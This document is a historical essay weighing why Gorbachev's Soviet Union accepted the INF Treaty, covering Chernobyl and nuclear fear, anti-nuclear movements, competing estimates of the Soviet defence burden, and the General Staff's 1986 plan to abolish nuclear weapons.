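Gorbachev knew little about nuclear weapons before he took office, and what he learned appalled him. In a 1994 interview that Zubok quotes, he said he had read the report on nuclear winter, the prediction that smoke from burning cities would block out the sun, and knew that a thousandth of the existing weapons could destroy all life. He also described a drill in which he had to order retaliation for an incoming attack: "I will not press the button even for training purposes." Colleagues he asked to deal with nuclear matters came to him "in a state of shock" after they began receiving the documents. He was recalling this years later and had every reason to present himself as a man of peace, but his account suggests that responsibility for the weapons could frighten a leader even without a crisis.

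Chernobyl also showed what radiation could do to the country. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, later wrote that it "tore the blindfold from our eyes" and convinced the leadership that politics could not be separate from morality. Gorbachev drew a more strategic lesson, arguing during Nixon's visit to Moscow that a country could gain nothing by arming against a weaker rival, because the rival could set off all its nuclear devices on its own soil and slowly kill its enemy as well as itself. In late May, about a month after the accident, he told senior diplomats in a closed speech that world war was "the absolute evil" and that nobody could win such a war or the arms race.

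The generation of Soviet officials before Gorbachev had lived through the German invasion of 1941 and concluded that the country must never again be unprepared or have fewer weapons than its enemy. Their fear of war led them to build more missiles. The rescue operation at Chernobyl, with its troops and resettled towns, reminded many officials of that war, but Robert English argues that they drew the opposite lesson from the accident, because preparedness and secrecy had offered no protection and had perhaps made the disaster worse. This contrast is a serious problem for crisis fear as an explanation on its own, because Brezhnev's Politburo and Gorbachev's both feared nuclear war but drew opposite conclusions from it.

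Zubok calls the change in Gorbachev's outlook "nuclear learning" and divides it into two phases. Before Chernobyl, Gorbachev and his circle saw disarmament as a way to improve relations with the West, which they needed for reform at home. Afterwards they saw it as part of remaking both the Soviet Union and the world order. The threat of nuclear disaster was an important stimulus in both phases, but Zubok judges Gorbachev's reform agenda, new thinking and personality to have been as important, if not more so. Keeping up with the United States' arsenal had taken money and attention from civilian projects for decades. A reformer who wanted to return them to civilian use had to stop the arms race even if he did not fear war.

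Zubok's ranking is convincing, partly because Gorbachev used the accident as well as learning from it. He allowed the press to debate nuclear dangers openly for the first time and used Chernobyl to attack the heroic image of the Soviet nuclear programme, which helped him against people who opposed reform for other reasons. Zubok's division into phases is less convincing. He writes that after Chernobyl the leadership began to see disarmament as a moral imperative "independent of political calculations", yet in his own account Gorbachev boasted to the Politburo that October about a huge propaganda victory. Gorbachev also insisted on the package at Reykjavik, although Zubok thinks a proposal on intermediate-range missiles alone would have succeeded. If Gorbachev had come to see nuclear disarmament as a moral duty, he might have been expected to settle for an agreement on those missiles.

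### The anti-nuclear movements

Large numbers of Western Europeans protested against the Pershing II and cruise missiles in the early 1980s, while in the United States the "freeze" movement campaigned for both sides to stop adding to their arsenals. Von Hippel gives these movements a substantial share of the credit for the reductions, alongside Gorbachev and Reagan. He was involved himself, having gone to Moscow in February 1987 and discussed missile defence with the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov. But he and Zubok both describe how public fear could reach Soviet policy through scientists.

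The Soviet leadership had set up a committee under the physicist Roald Sagdeyev for controlled contacts with freeze activists. It was meant at least partly as propaganda, but Soviet officials also learned of the activists' ideas through it. After his first summit with Reagan, in Geneva in November 1985, Gorbachev brought Sagdeyev and Yevgeny Velikhov, who had led the Soviet study of SDI, into his inner group of advisers.

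The clearest result was the moratorium on nuclear tests that Gorbachev declared in the summer of 1985 and kept until February 1987, although the United States refused to join. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, whom Zubok quotes, credits the transnational disarmament movement with the idea and especially with its continuation. In July 1986 Velikhov arranged for an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, to install seismic stations around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Soviet officials had long treated foreign inspection as a cover for spying, yet they permitted this more than a year before the INF Treaty made inspection compulsory.

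The movements' effect on the missiles themselves is harder to judge. In the early 1980s they may even have delayed an agreement. According to Miles, Soviet officials had assured their Warsaw Pact allies that NATO would not manage to deploy the new weapons, and they ran a long propaganda campaign in Western Europe to prevent the deployment. As long as they hoped that Western protesters would stop the Pershings without any Soviet concessions, they had little reason to give up SS-20s for the same result.

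In a February 1987 memorandum to Gorbachev, Yakovlev gave the Soviet Union's image in Europe as one reason to offer a separate INF agreement. At an international forum in Moscow that month, Gorbachev appealed to the "giant social movement" against nuclear weapons. The protesters therefore had some influence on the decision, even if the Soviet leaders who wanted to impress them did not share their fear.

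### The timing test

If fear of war had produced the treaties, Soviet concessions should have come fairly soon after the frightening events.

| From | To | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of Able Archer, 11 November 1983 | Soviet walkout from the INF talks, 23 November 1983 | 12 days |
| Soviet walkout | Offer of a separate INF agreement, 28 February 1987 | 39 months |
| Gorbachev's abolition plan, 15 January 1986 | Chernobyl, 26 April 1986 | Just over 3 months |
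| Chernobyl | Reykjavik summit, 11–12 October 1986 | 5½ months |
| Chernobyl | Offer of a separate INF agreement | 10 months |

The Soviet Union first responded to the tension of 1983 by stopping negotiations. Fear may have contributed to its agreement a year later to resume talks, but its positions had hardly changed. Chernobyl is a better explanation in terms of timing, and Zubok connects it with the Soviet Union's decision soon afterwards, at the Stockholm talks on military confidence-building, to accept on-site inspection of conventional forces for the first time. But Gorbachev had proposed abolishing nuclear weapons three months before the accident, so Chernobyl at most strengthened a commitment he had already made in public. The INF offer also came ten months after the accident, which is long enough for many other causes to have played a part. The failure at Reykjavik, the Iran-Contra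 scandal and Sakharov's return from exile all happened in that period.

A defender of the crisis-fear explanation can reply that fear changes policy slowly. Andropov and Chernenko were ill and committed to the old policy, so the lesson of 1983 may not have affected policy until a younger leader who remembered it took power. Gorbachev plausibly fits, because he was Andropov's protégé and belonged to the Politburo's inner circle in 1983. Thirty-nine months is also not very long for a government to change its mind about its own security. But this reply would work almost as well for a delay of two years or six, so the dates don't show whether fear had a slow effect or none.

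Private papers from 1983 to 1985 could test the slow version, in which fear from those years led to later concessions, because Gorbachev and his allies did not yet have a disarmament policy to defend. The slow version would be well supported if they wrote to each other at the time about how close the country had come to war, and cited the same episodes when they later made concessions. The evidence so far is against it, at least for Able Archer. Miles lists Chernyaev's diary among the many Russian accounts that do not mention the exercise. In his memorandum of February 1987, Yakovlev based his argument on Reagan's political weakness and Soviet prestige.

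Sergei Akhromeyev and Kornienko were both close to the danger in autumn 1983, Akhromeyev as first deputy chief of the General Staff and Kornienko as the second-ranking official in the foreign ministry. If memories of that autumn made people willing to disarm, these two should have been among the keenest. Both supported disarmament in principle, but Akhromeyev at first resisted on-site inspection and the elimination of the SS-20s, and Kornienko held to strict parity with the United States until Gorbachev and Shevardnadze eased him out. Shevardnadze, who made some of the largest concessions, had spent 1983 running the republic of Georgia. The comparison is imperfect because soldiers and career diplomats had professional reasons to defend the weapons and positions they had worked on.

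Fear may only have lowered resistance to a policy that Gorbachev wanted for several reasons. Even Politburo members who later opposed his domestic reforms, such as Yegor Ligachev and Andrei Gromyko, supported nuclear disarmament, and Zubok describes Gorbachev appealing to a consensus that the country had to remove the threat of nuclear war. The Politburo had agreed since the 1970s that nobody could win such a war. That belief was too old to explain a change of policy in 1986 or 1987, but it helps explain why so few of Gorbachev's colleagues resisted the change.

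Historians could test the effect of Chernobyl more exactly by comparing the directives to Soviet negotiators in the Kataev papers from before and after April 1986. If the instructions on inspection changed within weeks, and the officials who drafted them gave the accident as a reason, that would be much better evidence of its influence than Shevardnadze's recollection that it tore off a blindfold. If the same changes were already in drafts from the winter before the accident, it probably only made them easier to defend.

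## The Soviet defence burden and what leaders knew of it

Economic strain could have pushed Moscow towards the treaties without any frightening event. But it explains the concessions only if the military was taking a large share of Soviet output and the people who made the concessions knew it. Estimates of this share, which economists call the defence burden, range from under 3 per cent to more than 20 per cent for 1980 alone, and few people in the Soviet government could have said which was right.

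### Secret budgets and heavy rubles

The defence budget that the Soviet Union published each year in the 1970s and early 1980s was always 17 or 18 billion rubles. The economic historian Mark Harrison (2003), in *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?*, calculates that this was 2.8 per cent of output in 1980 and calls it "a transparent lie". Officials had moved weapons purchases and military research to the civilian parts of the state budget, because Soviet diplomats kept proposing that both sides cut their military budgets and needed a figure that made the proposals look sincere. In an article for the Hoover Institution, Harrison points out that the official sum was less than Soviet consumers spent on sugar and sweets in state shops.

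Even an honest total would have been hard to interpret, because the state set the prices. Arms factories sold weapons to the defence ministry below cost, and subsidies covered the difference. Specialists called the ministry's rubles "heavy" because each one bought more machinery than a civilian ruble did. In 1988 the ministry bought weapons and equipment for 34.2 billion rubles, and the economist Dmitri Steinberg estimated that the arms factories and their suppliers received another 44.7 billion rubles of support. By his estimate, the weapons and equipment therefore cost the economy 78.9 billion rubles, or 2.3 times what the ministry paid. The armed forces also got their soldiers cheaply, because conscripts could not leave for better wages.

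Even full access to the accounts might not have been enough. *Rubles, Dollars, and Power* (2018) mentions that a RAND Corporation team in the 1950s could account for only about half of US Air Force spending, despite having official American budget figures.

Economists also disagreed about which measure of the economy to compare defence spending with. The CIA's estimate of defence spending for 1980, 94 billion rubles, was 32 per cent of the Soviet state budget. It was 21 per cent of net material product, the Soviet measure of national income, which left out many services, but only 15 per cent of gross national product (GNP), the Western measure. Many economists also thought the CIA overstated Soviet GNP. If the economy was a quarter smaller than the CIA believed, the same spending would have been 20 per cent of GNP instead of 15.

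### What the estimates count

The CIA ignored the published budget and calculated its own total. Analysts used intelligence to estimate how many tanks, missiles, soldiers and other items the Soviet Union paid for in a year, then multiplied each quantity by an estimate of what it would cost in the United States. They then worked out a ruble total, using Soviet prices where they knew them and estimated conversion rates where they did not. Pricing in dollars tends to exaggerate the Soviet effort because it values conscripts at American volunteers' wages, so the ruble total is the better guide to the burden.

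In 1976 the CIA sharply raised its ruble estimates of Soviet defence spending, after a Soviet figure of 50 billion rubles for 1970 came to light. That was more than twice the agency's own estimate for that year. The CIA said it would have made the change anyway because it was already revising its prices. If so, the estimates rose because the agency had concluded that the Soviet Union paid more to produce its weapons, not because it had found more of them. This made the arms industry look less efficient and the defence burden heavier.

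William Lee, a former CIA employee, and the economist Steven Rosefielde accused the agency of colluding in Soviet disinformation. Lee took the total output of the Soviet machinery industry, subtracted what went to civilian users and counted the rest as weapons. Harrison warns that with this method a small error in the large numbers produces a large error in the remainder. Yet Lee's and Rosefielde's results were close to the CIA's. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) started from the published budget, added shares of other budget items and got a much lower total. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) used similar methods but reached a higher total than the CIA.

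Noel Firth and James Noren, who defended the CIA's work in a 1998 history of its estimates, put the burden at 15 per cent for 1980. In *The Price of the Past* (1997), Clifford Gaddy instead used the defence sector's share of the workforce and got 20 per cent. This avoids the problem of heavy rubles, but it treats a conscript's year as worth as much as an engineer's.

The highest estimate of the Soviet defence burden comes from a document of doubtful origin. In 1991 or 1992 the economist Peter Wiles received an unsolicited photocopy of a secret report dated January 1981. The report, signed by Boris Konoplev, a regional party official, put defence spending for 1980 at 165.6 billion rubles. Harrison removed the items that international accounting rules do not count as defence and got 22 per cent of GNP. But he cannot show that the report is genuine. Many of its figures are suspiciously exact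 percentages of one another, and almost no other evidence supports a total that high.

| Estimate for 1980 | Billion rubles | Share of GNP | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official budget at the time | 17.1 | 2.8% | Mainly upkeep of the forces |
| SIPRI | 48.7 | 7.9% | The official budget plus shares of other budget items |
| Official budget on the definition of 1989 | 48.9 | 7.9% | Adds weapons and research, at subsidised prices |
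| Steinberg | 81.2 | 13.1% | Adds spending he thought the national accounts hid |
| CIA | 94 | 15.2% | Weapons, people and activities, each priced separately |
| Lee | 93–106 | 15.0–17.1% | Machinery left over after civilian uses, plus other military costs |
| DIA | 96–107 | 15.5–17.3% | The official budget plus items hidden elsewhere |
| Gaddy (early 1980s) | none | 20% | Share of the workforce in the defence sector |
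| Konoplev report, after Harrison's adjustments | 138.1 | 22.3% | Upkeep, weapons, research and forces abroad |

Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, put Soviet defence spending at 15 to 20 per cent of output, citing figures from the CIA and Gaddy. They add that this was at least four times the American level, which cannot be right if the United States was spending 6 per cent, as Harrison says; two and a half to three times is closer. They also put defence at roughly 40 per cent of the Soviet budget, while the highest of the Western estimates Harrison compares is 36 per cent.

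The evidence best supports a defence burden of about 15 per cent. Steinberg questioned Soviet statisticians and former arms managers in Moscow in 1990 and 1991, and the highest total he could reach for 1989 was 133 billion rubles, which is also roughly 15 per cent. His method did not rely on the CIA's counts of tanks and missiles. When he included wider costs, such as foreign aid and preparations for wartime mobilisation, he got 20 to 21 per cent for 1987 and 1988. Part of the difference between 15 and 20 per cent therefore depends on how defence is defined.

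### A heavy burden on a slowing economy

Soviet military spending had been high for years before Gorbachev took office, but economic growth had slowed. According to the CIA's *Gorbachev and the Military* (1987), output grew by 4 per cent a year from 1966 to 1975, 2.3 per cent from 1976 to 1980 and 2.2 per cent from 1981 to 1984. While growth was fast, the leadership could increase spending on weapons, consumers and new factories at the same time, but after 1975 it had to choose among them.

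These growth figures are probably too high. Brooks and Wohlforth compare them with the lower estimates of the Russian economist Grigorii Khanin, and note that Soviet goods were often so poor that some of the recorded output was useless. Even on the CIA's figures, the American economy grew about 1 percentage point a year faster than the Soviet one in the decade before 1985. The Soviet economy had never been more than 57 per cent as large as the American one, a peak the CIA dated to 1970. At that size, a country has to spend 10.5 per cent of its output on defence to match a rival that spends 6 per cent.

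Slow growth can turn a steady military build-up into a problem. Suppose the defence burden starts at 15 per cent of output, output grows by 2 per cent a year and military spending by 4 per cent. After ten years the burden is 15 × (1.04 ÷ 1.02)¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. If output started at 100, it has grown to about 122, while military spending has grown from 15 to about 22, so the military has taken roughly a third of the added output.

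Soviet leaders seem to have avoided the worst of the growth in the defence burden before 1985. The CIA thought that spending on military hardware had grown by only 1 to 2 per cent a year since about 1976. Had the earlier pace continued, it calculated, defence would have taken nearly 20 per cent of output by the mid-1980s. If all military spending had grown by 1.5 per cent a year and output by 2.2 per cent, a burden of 15 per cent of output would have fallen to 14 per cent in ten years. However, Brooks and Wohlforth use Firth and Noren's figures in current prices, which show the burden rising in the early and mid-1980s. Both the CIA's estimate and these figures may be correct if weapons prices were rising faster than other prices, or if the growth was in something other than hardware.

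It is harder to say how far military spending caused the slowdown. Harrison notes that studies of market economies have found no consistent link between defence spending and growth. In standard economic theory, a country that moves 5 per cent of its output from consumption to defence makes its people poorer by that amount, but it can then grow as fast as before. The Soviet Union may have been different, because replacing labour with machines was harder in its factories. But Gorbachev reduced the military's claims on resources at the end of the 1980s, and the economy still began to collapse in 1990. A leader could still have blamed the arms race for the slowdown, even if it was not the main cause.

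### Who saw the real numbers

Most Soviet leaders never saw the military accounts. According to Generals Viktor Kulikov and Makhmut Gareev, only four men knew the true scale of military funding: the General Secretary, the prime minister, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Gorbachev remembered the number as "two or three". Yuri Masliukov, who ran the Military-Industrial Commission under Gorbachev, said that even some Politburo members did not know the totals before 1988. Officials could not send the figures to a typing pool and had to pass the papers from hand to hand.

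Gorbachev joined the Politburo as a full member in 1980. By his account, questioning Dmitry Ustinov, the defence minister until 1984, about military spending would have been a serious breach of protocol. In his memoirs he says that when he took over he found the military was spending 20 per cent of output, not 6. Harrison doubts this, because nothing Moscow published later supports the figure and it would be surprising if anyone had given Gorbachev numbers based on GNP as early as 1985. His claims also grew with time. The Gorbachev Foundation's later retrospective, *Perestroika and New Thinking*, puts military spending at 25 to 30 per cent of output in some years, and a larger burden makes his decision to end the arms race look more necessary.

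Brooks and Wohlforth argue that Gorbachev's statements about the defence burden closely match experts' best estimates. But for the size of the burden they cite his memoirs, which he wrote after Western estimates had circulated for years, so the match is weak evidence of what he knew in 1985.

Soviet leaders could tell that the country was in trouble without knowing the exact figure. The historian Mark Kramer found Politburo transcripts from 1980 to 1984 full of worries about declining Soviet power. Gorbachev's aide Vadim Medvedev recalled that the leadership assumed industrial growth had stopped at the beginning of the 1980s and real incomes had fallen. When Gorbachev warned in October 1986 that the country would lose another round of the arms race, he added that Japan and West Germany might soon put their resources behind the United States. He could make this comparison of economies without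 knowing what Soviet weapons cost.

### The official figure of 1989

In November 1986 the Central Committee resolved to be more open about military matters, partly because the published budget was making Gorbachev's diplomacy less believable. The Kataev papers show that a small group including Marshal Akhromeyev had to find a way to carry this out, and that in April 1987 Oleg Beliakov, who oversaw the defence industry for the Central Committee, reported that the state planners refused to publish the real total. He suggested inventing a total that would include the 20 billion rubles already in the published budget and make the defence burden look "not worse" than in the advanced capitalist countries. Harrison thinks that by "not worse" he meant no lower.

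Akhromeyev opposed publishing the true figure because he thought it was too small. He expected that foreigners would not believe the Soviet Union had matched American power so cheaply, and that countries buying Soviet arms would find out how little they cost to make. He also thought myths about huge military spending were useful because they gave people a reason for their low standard of living. That summer officials drafted a memorandum for seven senior figures, five of them Politburo members, which repeated his worries about credibility and foreign trade and proposed delaying publication by two or three years. The draft also cited the CIA's estimate of 15 to 17 per cent, so the American figure was circulating near the top of the Soviet government by then at the latest.

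The delay lasted until 1989. In March the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, was still claiming that the military got only 3 per cent of output, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Embattled Soviet Economy*. On 7 April Gorbachev announced in London that military spending would fall by more than 14 per cent, but did not say what the current level was. Hansard records a British minister complaining that she had "no baseline on which to calculate". On 30 May Gorbachev told the new Soviet parliament that military spending totalled 77.3 billion rubles, or 8.4 per cent of output.

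The Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Puts Military Budget at $119 Billion* reported that Akhromeyev, by then Gorbachev's adviser, told journalists that "for the first time, we know ourselves what we are spending". The remark is odd because he was a former chief of the General Staff and supposedly one of the four men who had always known the spending figures. Perhaps they had known what the defence ministry paid, but nobody had added up the subsidies. CIA analysts thought the real total could be 130 to 160 billion rubles and suspected that Soviet officials still did not know the full scale of the subsidies.

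Harrison concludes from the dispute over disclosure that none of the officials involved saw the burden as unbearable. This is a serious objection to economic strain as an explanation, because he uses papers from the time. William Odom, who studied the Soviet military's collapse, found that senior officers uniformly described the burden as more than the economy could bear, but he relied on interviews and memoirs. However, the officials in Kataev's files had reasons to think defence cheap. They commanded the forces or oversaw the arms industry, and they counted in heavy rubles.

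Gorbachev's view was closer to that of Odom's officers. After he announced the troop cuts of December 1988, the Politburo discussed publishing the size of the defence burden to answer critics at home. According to Brooks and Wohlforth, he refused because he thought the cuts would seem absurdly small to people who learned how much defence cost. Akhromeyev, by contrast, had feared that the true figure would look too low.

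### What the INF Treaty saved

In February 1988 Major General Vladimir Medvedev told a Supreme Soviet panel that the INF Treaty would save the country $83 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arms Pact Will Save $80 Million, Soviet General Says*. He said the missiles and other equipment that Moscow had to destroy were worth $33 million to $41.5 million. The armed forces could keep another $250 million worth of equipment. Akhromeyev told the same panel that the treaty would free several tens of thousands of soldiers, but that only 3 to 4 per cent of them would retire on pensions. Younger men could continue serving elsewhere in the forces, so the saving in pay was probably small.

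The official total of 77.3 billion rubles for 1989 was worth about $119 billion at the exchange rate of the time. Medvedev's $83 million saving was 0.07 per cent of that, or about six hours of Soviet military spending. If the CIA's higher range for the total is right, the saving was 0.03 to 0.04 per cent. The comparison is rough because the two figures are a year apart, it is unclear whether Medvedev meant a yearly or a one-time saving, and he may have left out missiles the Soviet Union would otherwise have built. But the saving would have to be 14 times his figure to reach even 1 per cent of the official budget.

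Cutting conventional forces offered far greater savings than the INF Treaty. In a breakdown of the 1989 budget that Harrison uses, the ground forces received 21 billion rubles and the navy and air force about 12 billion each, together well over half the total. The 14 per cent cut in military spending that Gorbachev proposed in May 1989 was worth $17.3 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Cites Costs of Military*, more than 200 times the savings General Medvedev claimed for the INF Treaty. The troop cuts of 1988 and the CFE Treaty therefore fit a motive of saving money much better than the destruction of the SS-20s does.

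Gorbachev's five-year plan for 1986 to 1990 increased military spending, in the hope that faster growth would pay for it, and he supported the increases until 1988. He offered the separate INF agreement in February 1987, while that policy was still in force. Brooks and Wohlforth put the budget deficit at 6.2 per cent of output in 1987, 11 per cent in 1989 and 14 per cent in 1990, the year of the CFE Treaty. They date the truly radical turn in Gorbachev's foreign policy to about 1988, when his economic programme was visibly failing and Moscow had already signed the INF Treaty.

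### The treaty as a way to larger savings

Someone who thinks economic strain was the main cause can reply that Gorbachev never expected to gain financially from the INF Treaty itself, but wanted better relations with the West so that he could spend less on the rest of the military. In October 1987 the CIA gave a similar account, in which he was using arms control to contain the foreign threat and gain "breathing room" while he rebuilt Soviet industry. He had reportedly told his commanders in Minsk in July 1985 that arms control was part of a plan to reduce the defence burden.

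The CIA's account also explains why Gorbachev might have wanted a treaty years before the savings arrived. The agency believed that earlier investment had given arms factories the capacity to build most of the weapons expected through 1989. Gorbachev could therefore put new investment into civilian machinery for a few years without seriously weakening the forces. But around 1990 he would have to decide how much to spend on the next generation of weapons, which would be easier if the West looked less dangerous. Brooks and Wohlforth add that Soviet leaders hoped a smaller military role abroad would loosen the Western alliance, which would improve the balance of power without new Soviet spending.

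An end to the arms race could have saved a great deal. In the earlier calculation, military spending that grew by 4 per cent a year raised the burden from 15 to about 18 per cent in a decade. If an end to the arms race had held that growth to 2 per cent, the burden would have stayed at 15. In an economy the size of the Soviet one in 1989, the difference of about 3 per cent of output would have been worth almost 30 billion rubles a year, more than 500 times the saving that General Medvedev claimed. On this view, the SS-20s were a good thing to trade because giving them up cost the economy little.

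This is a good reply, but it makes the economic explanation depend on what Gorbachev expected Western governments to do. It also does not explain why he chose this concession, since he could have tried to improve relations by withdrawing troops from Eastern Europe, which would have saved money as well. Yakovlev's memorandum of February 1987 only partly supports the reply, because the Soviet Union's image in Europe was just one of Yakovlev's reasons for the offer. Economic strain is a convincing reason for Gorbachev to have wanted some kind of agreement by 1987, but a much weaker one for accepting the elimination of these particular missiles while his military budget was still growing.

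## Gorbachev's 1986 plan to abolish nuclear weapons

On 15 January 1986, Gorbachev proposed that all the nuclear powers give up their nuclear weapons by the end of 1999. This was thirteen months before he offered to give up the SS-20s in a separate treaty. The plan came before both Chernobyl and the failure of his economic programme, which makes it important evidence for the view that his convictions produced the treaties, although the General Staff wrote it, not Gorbachev.

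### The three stages

Gorbachev sent the plan to Reagan in a letter dated 14 January and made it public the next day, without waiting for a reply. The table lists the plan's stages, which the State Department's official history summarises.

| Stage | Timing | Soviet Union and United States | Other nuclear powers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 to 8 years | Halve the weapons that can reach each other's territory, leaving at most 6,000 warheads each; eliminate medium-range missiles in Europe; stop nuclear tests | Britain and France do not build up their forces |
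| 2 | Starts by 1990, lasts 5 to 7 years | Finish the halving, then eliminate tactical weapons, with ranges of up to 1,000 km | Britain, France and China freeze their arsenals, then eliminate tactical weapons; all testing ends |
| 3 | Starts by 1995, ends by the close of 1999 | Eliminate all remaining nuclear weapons | The same, with a universal agreement never to build them again |

The whole plan depended on a ban on "attack space weapons". Both governments were to stop developing, testing and deploying them, which would have ended much of SDI. Gorbachev also wanted strict observance of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted defences against missiles. He would accept on-site inspection. No stage covered troops, tanks or aircraft, although NATO relied on nuclear weapons to offset the larger Soviet forces in Europe.

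### The authors in the General Staff

Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, trace the plan to the spring of 1985, soon after Gorbachev took office. Marshal Akhromeyev told the diplomat Georgii Kornienko that he and General Nikolai Chervov, head of the General Staff's Legal and Treaty Department, were secretly preparing a programme to eliminate all nuclear weapons. Kornienko supported the idea, and a few military experts had a draft nearly ready by midsummer. Hardly anyone else knew about it until the end of the year.

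Akhromeyev and Kornienko were waiting for a moment when both Gorbachev and the Americans might welcome their plan. They thought it had come after the Geneva summit of November 1985, where Gorbachev discovered that Reagan also wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. At the end of December, Akhromeyev reported the plan to the defence minister, Kornienko took it to Eduard Shevardnadze, and Chervov carried it to Gorbachev, who was on holiday by the Black Sea. Gorbachev approved it and presented it to the Politburo. Zubok writes in Boston Review that Gorbachev had also asked the Soviet arms negotiators for new ideas that New Year's Eve and told them to repeat their answers to the Politburo. Gorbachev chose the plan from Akhromeyev and Kornienko, who had worked separately from these negotiators.

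Most of this chronology comes from a memoir by Akhromeyev and Kornienko and another by General Viktor Starodubov, a Soviet arms control expert. All three had an interest in showing that soldiers and career diplomats had thought of disarmament before the reformers took credit for it. But the reformers also accepted that the plan came from the General Staff, and thought less of it for that reason.

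On 18 January 1986 Chernyaev wrote in his diary that Gorbachev seemed to have decided "to end the arms race at all costs", and that the country had to be free of this burden before it could revive. By the time he wrote his memoirs, he thought the plan was mainly military propaganda. The diary is better evidence of what reformers thought in January, because by then Chernyaev knew who had drafted the plan and how badly Gorbachev had later fallen out with the military.

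Professional soldiers wrote the most radical proposal of Gorbachev's first year in office, and he accepted it. The explanation from convictions would suggest instead that he had to bypass them. His beliefs may explain why he chose the plan, but not where it came from.

### Soviet studies of nuclear war in Europe

The General Staff had its own reasons to doubt the value of nuclear weapons. Soviet doctrine required armies to advance 150 km a day in a European war, and one plan called for Czechoslovak forces to reach Dijon, in eastern France, in nine days. In 1968 and 1972 the General Staff's research institute studied such an advance on a nuclear battlefield. According to Colonel Vitaly Tsygichko, whom Savranskaya and Blanton cite, the institute found that the troops could not have covered even 50 km a day and that most would have died of radiation poisoning.

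Nuclear weapons would therefore have cancelled out the Soviet Union's main military advantage, its large army. Other Soviet planners doubted that this advantage was so large. After studying Israeli air operations in 1967 and 1973 and American ones in Vietnam, they concluded that NATO's aircraft and tactical nuclear weapons might offset the Warsaw Pact's numbers on the ground. A CIA compilation of secret reports from inside the Pact describes "a certain sense of desperation" among Soviet air planners, despite heavy spending on new aircraft weapons by 1980–81.

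The planners could not turn these findings into official policy. Communist Party doctrine held that the Soviet side would win any war with capitalism, so formal scenarios had to end in victory. Tadeusz Pióro, a former officer of the Polish General Staff, later called the war plans "science fiction".

The evidence for the studies comes mainly from veterans' recollections, Warsaw Pact files and Western intelligence. The studies also do not explain why officers began drafting an abolition plan in 1985, 13 years after the second study. Savranskaya and Blanton argue that the new thinking about war stayed among the planners while relations with the United States worsened and a series of ailing leaders ran the country. When Gorbachev came to power, the planners had a leader they could take it to. If so, the studies made the plan possible but did not trigger it.

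### Propaganda, advantage or sincere goal

Soldiers who accepted these studies could have wanted to abolish nuclear weapons without any interest in new thinking. If nuclear weapons would stop a Soviet advance, abolishing them would make the Soviet army useful again. Starodubov later claimed that Akhromeyev reasoned this way and thought that, if the Americans happened to accept, Moscow could "make full use of its advantage in conventional weapons". The plan's first stage would also have removed the Pershing II.

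Starodubov is an imperfect witness. His 2007 memoir is titled *From Disarmament to Capitulation*, and portraying the original plan as shrewd made Gorbachev's later concessions look worse. But American officials saw the same imbalance at once, and the omission of conventional forces from the plan's three stages fits his account.

Andrei Grachev, Gorbachev's spokesman and biographer, says that the plan's drafters saw almost no chance that the United States would accept it. They expected to gain a strong negotiating position and some good propaganda, much as the American drafters of the zero option had in 1981. Anatoly Dobrynin, the ambassador who delivered the plan, acknowledged its "elements of propaganda". The Soviet embassy published it as a full-page advertisement in the New York Times, according to von Hippel.

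Grachev's comparison with the zero option is a reason not to dismiss the plan as only propaganda. Reagan's officials did not expect Moscow to accept the zero option, but when it did, Washington could not easily refuse an outcome it had proposed itself. The abolition plan could have had the same effect on the Soviet officials who drafted it.

Gorbachev seems to have taken the plan more seriously than they did. He thought Reagan might accept it, and he was angry when the West responded slowly. On 4 April he asked visiting American congressmen, if they believed the plan was propaganda, "why not catch Gorbachev at his word". He might have said this for effect, but he made a similar complaint in an internal document described in the National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016). He said the Americans had answered a nuclear proposal by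 raising the issue of conventional weapons, and added that "we are prepared to resolve that issue as well". The Archive's editors think this was probably the first time anyone had said that in internal Soviet discussions. His statement is hard to reconcile with the idea that Gorbachev, as opposed to Akhromeyev, wanted abolition to exploit a larger army.

Grachev also claims that Gorbachev used the plan to "trap" his own military into supporting very deep cuts. This is plausible, since generals could hardly call halving the strategic forces reckless after the General Staff had proposed it. But Grachev was writing more than 20 years later. If there was a trap, it only partly worked, because the military establishment still objected that summer to trading the SS-20s for the Pershings, even though the first stage of the General Staff's own plan would have removed both from Europe.

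### The response in Washington

Shultz received the letter from Dobrynin on 15 January and telephoned John Poindexter, Reagan's national security adviser. In his account, which the State Department quotes, Shultz says he called the letter "very different from anything we have seen before". Reagan wrote in his diary that day that "we'd be hard put to explain how we could turn it down". Paul Nitze, a senior arms control adviser, remembered Reagan asking why they should wait until 2000 to abolish nuclear weapons.

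Officials gave Reagan three options. He could keep the existing American positions, restate the Soviet plan in American terms and offer something new only on intermediate-range missiles, or make new offers on strategic and space weapons as well. In *Responding to Gorbachev's Arms Control Proposal*, Shultz (1986) recommended the most ambitious option and urged Reagan to "transform Gorbachev's concept" to match his own vision. Shultz recalls in his memoirs telling sceptical officials that the president thought abolition was "a hell of a good idea". But his memorandum to Reagan was more cautious. He wanted SDI to continue and abolition to wait for intrusive verification, a better conventional balance, a ban on chemical weapons and progress on regional conflicts.

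Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, preferred to change nothing. In the Defense Department's *Choosing a Response to the Gorbachev Proposal*, he called the plan "a rather transparent attempt" to divert the Geneva talks and kill SDI. He also objected to removing medium-range missiles from Europe alone. By his calculation, even the compromise option would leave Moscow with at least 85 missiles and 255 warheads in Asia, which it could drive within range of Europe in hours or days. Kenneth Adelman, head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told Reagan the plan was "bait to stop SDI". But in his memorandum, *Responding to Gorbachev's January Proposal* (1986), he conceded that Moscow had moved a little on intermediate-range missiles.

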